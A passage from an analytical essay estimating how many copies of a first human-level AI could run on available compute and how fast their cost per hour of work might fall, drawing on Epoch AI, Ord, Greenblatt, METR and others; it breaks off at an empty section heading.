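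Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, that is four times the total computing power in Finnveden's estimate. Under his assumptions, four times the hardware can train a model twice as large on twice the data, so the lower bound doubles to about 45 million tokens a second.

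Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, used a different method and reached a much larger number. He assumed that the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. He concluded that the developer could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

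Karnofsky's figure is a total amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training lasted. A cluster that performed 10³⁰ operations in 100 days could run more than a billion copies, and one that took three years could run about 100 million.

His figure for the computing power needed to run each copy comes from a report that estimated AI's needs partly from the computing power of the human brain. That would be very little for a language model trained with the same amount of computation. A dense model trained with 10³⁰ operations at Finnveden's ratio would have about 90 trillion parameters. With 10¹⁴ operations a second, each copy could generate only about one token every two seconds, whereas people think at roughly eight tokens a second on the conversion Epoch AI uses. Several hundred million copies is therefore plausible if AGI needs as little computing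 power to run as some estimates for the brain suggest, but the amount of computation used in training does not alone guarantee it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects a number between these estimates. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, which matches the cluster sizes he expects by about 2027. He expects each instance to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software might slow it down. Without such delays, a million instances would do the work of 10 to 100 million people.

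### Changes in how developers build and run models

The formula 3D ÷ T applies to a dense model trained on a fixed body of text. Developers have since moved away from that design in several ways.

Many models are now sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces the compute needed for both training and running, so the formula still works if N counts only the active parameters. The inactive parameters still take up memory.

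Developers also train many models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to serve. For a fixed training budget, raising the ratio from 20 to 500 means training a model a fifth of the size on five times as much data. The training cluster can then generate five times as many tokens a second.

Reinforcement learning changes the calculation more. The model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes another 6N. If the developer trains on every token the model generates, the compute used for each token in the training run could generate four tokens with the finished model. If the developer discards most attempts, the ratio falls towards one, because the cluster was already spending nearly all its time running the model. *Compute Forecast*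 (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, projects that reinforcement learning and other training after the initial training on text will grow from 40% of a leading company's training compute in 2024 to more than 90% in 2027. Such a company would be running many copies of the model before training had finished.

The time chips spend reading from memory reduces the number of copies that can run. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far (the KV cache). The chip's arithmetic units spend much of this time waiting. Epoch AI assumes that chips running OpenAI's models achieve only about 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. If a cluster achieved 40% of its theoretical speed in training but 10% when running the model, it would generate a quarter as many tokens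 as the formula implies.

Dean considers a specialised chip that he expects in 2027, with 17.8 terabytes of fast memory. A model with ten trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, fills 5 terabytes. After setting aside some space for other uses, he has 11 terabytes left for KV caches, enough for 440 copies with a context of about 20,000 tokens each. A thousand chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, for a total of about 20 million tokens a second.

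The same thousand chips could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The developer would spread the model over groups of ten chips and run only ten copies on each group. Each copy would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall to 1.35 million tokens a second. A developer in a hurry might accept that loss, since some work has to happen in sequence and extra copies would not finish it sooner.

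Long reasoning adds tokens to each task and also takes up memory. If each copy in Dean's first arrangement kept track of 200,000 tokens, its cache would be ten times larger and a chip could hold only 44 copies.

### Counts from 2025

Dean's own estimate counts the AI copies doing research inside the leading company in 2027. He expects that company to use 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute and to devote 6% of its share to running these copies. This gives 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in the first quarter, rising to 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the last. He equates 230 tokens a second with about 20 times the speed of human thought. By that conversion, the copies would do the thinking of about 6 million people in the first quarter and about 22 million in the last. His summary gives a higher estimate for the end of the year, about a million copies at 50 times human speed.

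The hardware forecast has held up so far. Dean projected that the leading company would use an average of 1 million H100 equivalents during 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI went from having about 390,000 to 1.7 million over the year. The software forecast is much more speculative. The projected population doubles during 2027 partly because Dean assumes that AI researchers will build a better model with a fifth as many parameters.

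The count of OpenAI's "digital workers" by Epoch AI, introduced earlier, starts from a model that already existed in 2025, GPT-5. The article estimates the model's daily output in two ways:

- OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably takes 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.
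- ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. If each accounts for 4,000 tokens, and outside programmers' use of the model adds another quarter, the total is about 20 trillion tokens a day.

Combining the two gives a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 220 million a second. This is ten times Finnveden's lower bound, although OpenAI was running its models on only about half as much hardware as he assumed. The estimate is higher mainly because GPT-5 is much smaller than the model he assumed. Epoch AI estimates that each GPT-5 token takes about 40 to 220 times less computing.

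The article then compares this output with human work, again in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At one machine token per human token, GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to reach the same result. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, its output would match that of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combines the methods into a median estimate of 7 million people, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

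Estimates based on the human brain are lower. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's hardware could run the equivalent of only about 100,000 brains. The article describes this as 500 times fewer than its main estimate, but by its own figures it is about 60 times fewer. If a brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the lower figure Karnofsky used, the same hardware could run the equivalent of more than a million.

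All these figures leave out the tasks that GPT-5 could not complete. Nobody knows how many tokens an AGI would need for those, and it might also use more compute per token.

### Tokens per human hour

Of the quantities here, the number of tokens an AI needs to match an hour of human work affects the copy count most. The table applies different values of this number to three token supplies: the cluster in the worked example (5.2 million tokens a second), Finnveden's lower bound (22 million), and OpenAI's estimated output in 2025 (220 million). It assumes the hardware runs all day and people work eight hours a day.

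| Tokens per human hour | Worked example | Finnveden's lower bound | OpenAI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.9 million workers | 8 million | 79 million |
| 100,000 | 560,000 | 2.4 million | 24 million |
| 1 million | 56,000 | 240,000 | 2.4 million |
| 10 million | 5,600 | 24,000 | 240,000 |
| 100 million | 560 | 2,400 | 24,000 |

The first row corresponds to the speed of human thought, and the next two to GPT-5's range on METR's tasks. An AGI that reached human level only by reasoning at great length, or by making many attempts and keeping the best, would belong in a lower row. If the first AGI used 100 million tokens an hour, few copies could run even on OpenAI's hardware, much as Shulman and Sandberg expected in their hardware-limited case.

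Which row applies also depends on the job. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 needs few tokens to translate a text. The same system could therefore do the work of tens of millions of translators, but of only thousands of workers in a job that is difficult for it. A single count of AGI copies averages over these jobs, and the jobs with the fewest AI workers available might hold back the rest.

### How much compute is free for copies

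The supply of chips is less uncertain than the number of tokens per hour. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The estimates include rented chips, which matter because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
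|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Most of the R&D compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that the training runs that produce released models use a small fraction of it.

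Estimates of the number of copies based on the chips used in a single training run leave out most of a developer's chips. Suppose the developer splits its chips evenly between research and inference, and the final training run uses 10% of the year's research compute over 100 days. The run would occupy a little over a third of the research chips, or about 18% of all the developer's chips. The whole stock could therefore run more than five times as many copies as the training cluster.

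A developer that had just built an AGI would have to decide which other work to interrupt to run it. The next table shows how many AI workers OpenAI could have run at the end of 2025, depending on that choice. It uses the same ratio of workers to chips as Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million, so it again covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do.

| Compute given to copies | H100 equivalents | Digital workers |
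|---|---|---|
| 6% of OpenAI's compute, as in Dean's forecast | 105,000 | 1.5 million |
| All of OpenAI's inference compute | 870,000 | 13 million |
| All of OpenAI's compute | 1.74 million | 25 million |
| All operational AI chips in the world | 16 million | 230 million |

OpenAI's inference chips serve about a billion users, so running AGI copies on all of them would mean giving up its existing products. Using the research chips would mean stopping experiments and training. Dean expects the leading company to avoid that, because automated researchers need compute for their experiments. In his forecast for late 2027, experiments take 35% of the company's compute and running the automated researchers takes 6%. He expects the share used to serve customers to fall from a third in 2024 to 13%, partly because the company delays releasing its best models.

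The internal share may already be rising. A summary in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That rate could not last long, since it would mean a four-thousandfold increase in a year, but it suggests that developers can quickly redirect compute to AI workers they find useful.

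A developer could also rent more hardware. Finnveden expects demand to run human-level AI on a large share of the world's chips, whether the developer buys compute, sells its software or has the software taken by a government. Karnofsky thinks the copies could earn money to rent more hardware, which might quickly bring their number into the billions. Even competitors will supply chips at a high enough price, as a 2026 deal shows. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

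However, the number of existing chips limits how much compute a developer can rent. OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could have expanded by a factor of seven to ten at most, and only by taking over every other developer's chips. Prices would rise long before that point. The hourly price of renting an AI chip has already risen by about 30% in 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

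This room for expansion is likely to shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15% and 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and both are growing faster than the industry as a whole. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% and reach about 80% within five years, because their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. A developer that already had 40% of the world's chips when it built the first AGI could expand to at most 2.5 times its original supply, even if it rented all the rest.

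A later AGI would start with many more copies, however. If the world's stock of hardware kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, nine times as much would be installed two years later. Provided each copy needs the same computing power, this leads again to Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion that the later the software arrives, the more copies can start work at once.

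## What the first AGI costs to run

Inference scaling could greatly increase the computing power that each copy needs, because a developer can use it to reach human-level ability sooner.

### Paying for ability at the moment of use

Ord begins with the results OpenAI published in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model. The model's score on a hard mathematics test rose both when OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning and when the model used more compute on each answer. A developer that gains little from further training can therefore still get better results by using more compute on each answer.

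Ord takes the exchange rate from earlier studies of how training and inference compute substitute for each other. They suggest that ten times as much inference often improves a model as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. His rule of thumb counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

**effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference**

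Ten times the inference then improves performance about as much as five times the pre-training, since 10^0.7 is about 5. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs about as well as one trained with 10²⁷.

Scaling up training raises running costs much less than getting the same improvement from inference. When developers use ten times the training compute, they usually make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on 3.2 times as much data, so each use costs about 3.2 times as much. Getting the same improvement from inference alone takes about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7) orders of magnitude more inference compute, which makes each use about 27 times as expensive. If training takes equally long in both cases, the developer that scaled up training also needed a cluster ten times larger, which can run about three times as many copies as before.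 The developer that relied on inference has the same cluster as before and can run only a 27th as many copies. On the first day, the developer that scaled up training could therefore run about 85 times as many copies of an equally capable system.

Ord expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour if earlier trends had continued. Their owners could then have run them at a large profit, used the money to rent more chips, and repeated the process. Each tenfold increase in inference may raise the cost of use by up to ten times, and if that cost exceeds human wages, this loop cannot start. Human-level systems might then exist for a period when few people can afford to use them, and researchers could use that time to study their safety and show them to world leaders. High running costs would also make stolen or openly released models less useful, because whoever obtained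 one would still need the chips to run it.

More inference helps some tasks much more than others. According to Ord, it helps most when a computer can check the answer or when a person would need to reason for a long time. A user might spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and nothing extra on a question that needs only quick judgement. This unevenness would push the dates when different occupations reach cost parity further apart.

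Many methods of using extra inference also stop helping at some point. Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times the normal amount, although on the ARC-AGI benchmark OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model (the cost of matching that result has since fallen steeply). METR's (2026) review of ways to measure AI ability cites a finding that newer models improve on older ones mainly by succeeding at more tasks and doing so more reliably, and less by becoming more efficient. This suggests that the 0.7 rule holds only over a limited range. If no amount of inference could bring today's models to human level, the first AGI would require a better-trained model, and its running cost would depend on how much extra inference that model still needed.

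### Spending the inference during training

Ord contrasts this with using the extra inference during training, which can leave the finished model cheap to run. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained this way in 2017. Its neural network could suggest a move without searching ahead. In each round of training, the program played 25,000 games against itself while searching through possible continuations, running the network thousands of times. The search made its play much stronger but required much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured, so the next round's search started from better suggestions.

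After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had an Elo rating of about 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. A language model trained in a similar way might be cheap to run as soon as it reached human level.

Much of the Go program's ability still depended on expensive search. Under the Elo formula, the version without search would win only about one game in 200,000 against the version with it. If AGI followed the same pattern, an affordable human-level system and a costly, far more capable one might appear at the same time. Ord is unsure whether the method would work as well for language models. It might stop improving early, need a larger model in each round, or take years of engineering. Much human work is also harder to score than Go, which has a clear winner.

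Developers can use inference in both ways, and the evidence about the balance is mixed. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises a later essay in which Ord argues that most recent gains in reasoning come from using more compute each time a model runs. However, Anthropic's accounts show a growing share of its compute being used inside the company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that serving customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. The rest includes experiments and the company's own use of its models, so only part of it can have gone into making released models cheaper to run.

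### Greenblatt's 20,000 workers

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the effect on the number of copies in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, a post from late 2024. He imagines that AI first matches top human experts in about three years, at ten times their cost. His calculation has three steps:

- OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples every year, it reaches about $15 million an hour after three years.
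- An expert costs $300 an hour, so the same work by AI costs $3,000 an hour. The developer can afford 5,000 copies at a time.
- The copies work day and night, or about four hours for every hour that a person works. They therefore do the work of 20,000 people.

**$15 million ÷ ($300 × 10) × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents**

Earlier estimates had implied tens or hundreds of millions.

Actual spending has followed his trend closely so far. Tripling $5 billion twice gives $45 billion for 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president testified in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion, or about $5.7 million an hour. At ten times the cost of an expert, this would pay for about 7,600 human equivalents. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) puts Anthropic's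 compute and infrastructure expenses at $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, or about $2.1 million an hour.

The next table repeats the calculation for other cost multiples, keeping the $300 wage and the four AI hours per human working hour.

| Cost of AI relative to an expert | Greenblatt's $15 million an hour | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2 million | 760,000 | 270,000 |
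| The same | 200,000 | 76,000 | 27,000 |
| 10 times | 20,000 | 7,600 | 2,700 |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 760 | 270 |

These numbers assume that the developer stops everything else and uses all its compute for expert work. OpenAI's figure for 2026 may be too low. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that between February and July the company raised the total compute bill it presents to investors, which covers a longer period, by more than 40%. An error of that size matters much less than an error in the cost multiple, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

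The calculation also works in reverse, from a number of copies to a cost. At Epoch AI's ratio of workers to chips, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run about 25 million "digital workers". If the chips cost $50 billion a year and each worker did 2,000 hours of human work in that time, an hour of work would cost about $1. Greenblatt's experts cost $3,000 an hour, but both figures could be right, because the $1 figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, while his covers work at the limit of what a future system can do.

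Greenblatt doubts that developers would always want to run thousands of expert-level copies at such a price. They might get more from the same compute by completing more tasks with less inference on each. He also expects efficiency to improve quickly, and thinks the costly period could plausibly last three months or less.

One reader replied that such a short delay would hardly change the strategic outcome. Greenblatt disagreed, because once expert-level work became cheaper, the old price might buy substantially superhuman work. On this view, abundant expert-level AI would arrive together with a small supply of more capable AI. Governments that planned only for large numbers of human-level workers would be unprepared for the more capable systems.

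### What difficult mathematics costs

A recent mathematics test gives real prices for work at the limit of an AI system's ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. A system must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

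GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. Four other systems, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. These costs alone are misleading, because nobody knew beforehand which attempts would succeed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) divides the $300 budget per problem by the 3% success rate and gets an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution.

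Astra solved a third problem because a pricing error let it spend more than intended. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers metered its use at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. The third solution cost $405, and the researchers left it out of the official score. Including the overspending, the run cost roughly $37,000 for three solutions, or about $12,000 each.

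Epoch AI then tried again with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Altogether, Astra solved five of the problems at a cost of more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved. Its 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, roughly 2% of the total. Most of the rest went to failed attempts, including 172 at 56 problems that Astra never solved.

Astra's successes were concentrated in a few problems. It solved one in all six attempts, which cost between $47 and $271 each, and another in all four. Every attempt failed on most of the other problems. An average cost per solution therefore obscures the difference between problems that Astra solved cheaply and problems whose cost to solve is unknown. A larger budget can still help with problems between these extremes, since Astra solved two of the five problems in only one of three attempts.

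These costs are hard to compare with a mathematician's pay, because nobody has added up the years that people spent failing to solve the same problems. At $120 an hour, $10,000 buys about two weeks of skilled work. That is very cheap for a result that, by Bloom's criterion, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. But an employer could not give Astra an arbitrary problem from the list and expect a solution for $10,000. The test also costs more than ordinary mathematics because it requires a proof in Lean. In an earlier case, the Lean version of an 18-page human-readable proof took 1.2 million lines.

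Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by the end of October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI designed the benchmark partly because AI companies disclose little about how much compute such results take.

### Agents and human wages

Software engineering allows a more direct comparison with wages, because researchers have measured how long people take to do the same tasks. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses a METR chart of how the performance of agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, rises with spending. Ord calculated an "hourly" cost by dividing what an agent spends on a task by the time a person would need for it. If an agent spends $20 on a task that takes an engineer two hours, its hourly cost is $10. On the same chart, an engineer cost about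 $120 an hour.

Ord's figures show how much the cost depends on the length of the task:

| Agent and task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its most economical | $0.40 |
| Grok 4, near its limit | $13 |
| GPT-5, tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5, tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3, at its most economical | $40 |
| o3, tasks of 1.5 hours, at its limit | $350 |

By these figures, running GPT-5 cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task. The second task was less than three times as long but cost about 25 times as much. The cost of paying a person rises roughly in proportion to the length of the task, so an agent can be far cheaper than an engineer on short tasks but lose that advantage on longer ones.

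Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are also rising from one generation of agents to the next, which would mean that practical use falls further behind what is technically possible. His data is thin, and this trend is much less clear than the rise in cost within each model. The chart covers only a few models, and it relies on METR's estimates for some of OpenAI's prices, which Ord suspects may be several times too high. All these agents are also well behind the best systems of late 2026.

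A July study (METR 2026) tested agents using newer models on a harder kind of work, the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Human contributors had already cut the training time to about 86 seconds, and interviews with two of them suggested that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR gave agents a budget of more than $10,000 and looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human work would have achieved as much as the agent's.

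The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, while the apparent gains from two older models were noise. On a small budget, the better agents were a good alternative to human engineers, but beyond a few thousand dollars the engineers would have achieved more for the same money. METR calls its estimate of human costs highly uncertain, and it didn't test people and agents working together.

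Ord's and METR's results indicate that an agent's cost on easy tasks is a poor guide to its cost on tasks near the limit of its ability. A system that has only just become able to do nearly all cognitive work would have many tasks near its limit, so the results support the idea that the first AGI would be expensive, at least for the hardest jobs. They don't show how expensive, because neither study measured a system that could do those jobs as well as a skilled person.

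### Failed attempts, checking and supervision

At Ord's figure of $350 an hour, o3 fails half the time. If failures are easy to spot and each new attempt has the same chance of success, the expected cost of a correct result is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success, which for o3 is $700 per hour of successful work.

Checking whether an attempt succeeded can also add to the cost. A computer can check a Lean proof for almost nothing, but in most jobs a person has to read the result and often correct it. METR argues that an ideal measure of cost would include every expense, including the agent's experiments. In METR's NanoGPT test, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and the researchers judged only about 70% of the best models' contributions good enough to merge into the project.

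Suppose a task takes an engineer eight hours at $120 an hour, for a total of $960. An agent attempts it for $10 and succeeds half the time, and an engineer needs two hours, or $240, to check each attempt. There are two obvious ways to handle failures:

- **Try again until an attempt succeeds.** The expected cost is ($10 + $240) ÷ 0.5, or $500.
- **Give failed tasks to the engineer.** The expected cost is $10 + $240 + 0.5 × $960, or $730.

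Retrying the agent and handing its failures to the engineer both cost less than having the engineer do everything, but they save much less than one might expect from the agent's $10 price. Making the agent free would only reduce the cost of retrying from $500 to $480. If the agent succeeded only 10% of the time, retrying would cost $2,500 and handing over failures would cost $1,114, so the employer would do better without it.

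This is a good objection to comparing an agent's computing bill with a wage, but it is weaker against estimates for an AGI, which by definition does the work as well as a skilled human. People also make mistakes, and employers already pay for managers, reviewers and abandoned projects. An AGI as reliable as a person should need about as much supervision for the same work, although employers might check it more closely at first because they don't know how it fails. Greenblatt's multiple of ten can be read as already including these costs, in which case we shouldn't add them again.

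Supervision may still limit how many copies an employer can use. If each copy needs one hour of human attention for every ten hours of work, 20,000 human equivalents need 2,000 full-time supervisors. With some early systems, employers could run out of qualified supervisors before they run out of chips.

### When compute is scarce

All these figures are for the cost of supplying AI, and users can pay much more. Suppose a copy of an AGI needs ten chips that rent for $3 an hour each, so it costs $30 an hour to run, and it does work worth $300 an hour. If there is far more such work than the world's chips can handle, anyone who can rent chips for less than $30 an hour each will profit from running another copy. Competition then pushes the rent towards $30 an hour per chip and the cost of a copy towards $300 an hour, even though the software and hardware are as good as before.

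In this situation, the price of AGI labour depends on the value of its work and hardly at all on what it originally cost to supply. When people can do the same work, human wages limit the price, because an employer can hire a person instead. The price can go higher if no available person could do the job, for example if a company needs a month of research done in a day. Less valuable uses of the same chips, such as answering casual questions, become more expensive or disappear.

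Greenblatt's calculation deliberately leaves out any rise in compute prices caused by demand for AI. If scarcity tripled chip prices, his $15 million an hour would pay for about 6,700 human equivalents instead of 20,000. A developer that owned its chips, or had fixed their price in a long contract, could still run 20,000.

AGI labour could therefore be expensive either because each copy uses a huge amount of compute, or because chips are scarce even though each copy uses few of them. In the first case, few copies can run and their owner earns little from each. In the second, many copies can run and somebody makes a large profit on every one. Only the second case starts the loop Ord describes, in which profits pay for more chips and more copies. To tell the two cases apart, an outside observer would need to know the owner's profit margin or the compute each copy uses, as well as the price.

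There are already some signs of scarcity. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware. After serving costs, it kept an estimated 85 cents of every dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier. If OpenAI's margin on Astra were similar, an Erdős solution priced at $10,000 would cost OpenAI about $1,500 in computing.

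Anthropic has also become more efficient, so its wide margins don't prove that scarcity is setting the price. The company cut the cost per task by about 40% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, partly through lower prices. The rise in chip rents may not last, since in December The Information carried a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Supply can evidently catch up with demand for present systems, but an AGI that could profitably do most office work would create much more demand, and new chip factories take years to build.

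## How quickly the cost falls

A high price limits the impact of the first AGI only while the price stays high. Suppose an hour of the AGI's work costs ten times an expert's hourly wage. If the cost halves every month, the AGI will be as cheap as the expert in less than four months, and the delay will hardly matter. If it halves every three years, human-level AI will exist for about a decade before most employers have any reason to use it.

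### Time to cost parity

Suppose the first AGI costs M times as much as a human doing the same work, and its cost falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it costs M ÷ fᵗ times as much as the human. It reaches cost parity when fᵗ equals M, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

**years to cost parity = ln(M) ÷ ln(f)**

An AI system that costs ten times as much as a human would match human cost in about 17 months if its cost falls fivefold a year, 12 months if it falls tenfold and 7 months if it falls fiftyfold. Starting at 100 times human cost only doubles these periods.

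The number of AI workers a developer can afford grows faster than this because spending on compute is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If spending grows by a factor of g each year, the number of workers grows by a factor of f × g. The next table starts from Greenblatt's 20,000 human equivalents at ten times human cost and assumes that spending triples every year.

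| Yearly fall in cost | Cost parity | 1 million workers | 100 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 54 months | 29 months | 64 months |
| 3-fold | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 5-fold | 17 | 17 | 38 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 14 | 30 |
| 50-fold | 7 | 9 | 20 |

The longest times in the last column are too optimistic, because spending can't keep tripling for that long. The developer Greenblatt describes starts out spending about $130 billion a year. Reaching 100 million workers would require spending more than $4 trillion a year if costs fell fivefold annually, and more than $40 trillion if they fell 1.7-fold. If spending stayed flat and costs fell tenfold a year, it would take 20 months to reach a million workers and 44 months to reach 100 million.

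Greenblatt thinks a tenfold gap might close in three months, which would require costs to fall at a rate of 10,000-fold a year. His example of rapid progress is GPT-4o mini, which was roughly as capable as GPT-4 and about 100 times cheaper a year and a half later. At that rate, about twentyfold a year, the gap would take nine months to close. His three-month estimate therefore depends on AI greatly speeding up research into its own efficiency.

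### Rival measurements

Estimates of f are based on the prices of current systems. They range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because researchers hold different things constant.

The fastest declines are in the price per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at an equivalent level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. According to Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, Epoch AI's results range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. According to a widely quoted figure from Stanford's AI Index, repeated in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of a million tokens at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell from $20 to $0.07 in just under two years, or about nineteenfold a year.

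Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used, and compared models with similar scores on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all models, the fall was only about half as large. The software engineering estimate is much less certain than the others because it rests on just 19 models.

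A newer Epoch AI study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), tracks the cost of using the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye estimate that this cost falls by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, they estimate, answering a doctoral-level science question to a fixed standard with OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna met the same standard for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less.

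To get these savings, a customer would have to switch to the cheapest suitable model whenever a new one appeared. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the full study, notes that real users don't do this.

Zhu's measure is closer to an ordinary price index. He combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability scale and estimated how the list price of a model with a given level of capability changed between January 2025 and July 2026. The price per token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Nearly all the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, while existing models hardly became cheaper. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although the margin of error allows for a modest decline.

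| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | Benchmark score, per token | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, including all tokens used | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score, cheapest model | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Capability of models on sale, per token | 1.7-fold (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4) |

Zhu finds a slower price decline than Epoch AI partly because he averages over the whole market. But even the cheapest model above a fixed level in his data became only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper per token each year. His estimate also depends on which models he includes. Among 56 models for which he had usage data in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about sevenfold a year, or 22-fold when he gave more weight to the models people used most. That sample is small and comes from a single marketplace, but it suggests that the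 slow average includes many models that few people buy.

For a developer deciding how to run an AGI, the cheapest method matters more than the market average, so the 5- to 13-fold estimates are more relevant than Zhu's. However, these estimates are still based on test performance, and they measure prices rather than costs.

### Why token prices and task prices diverge

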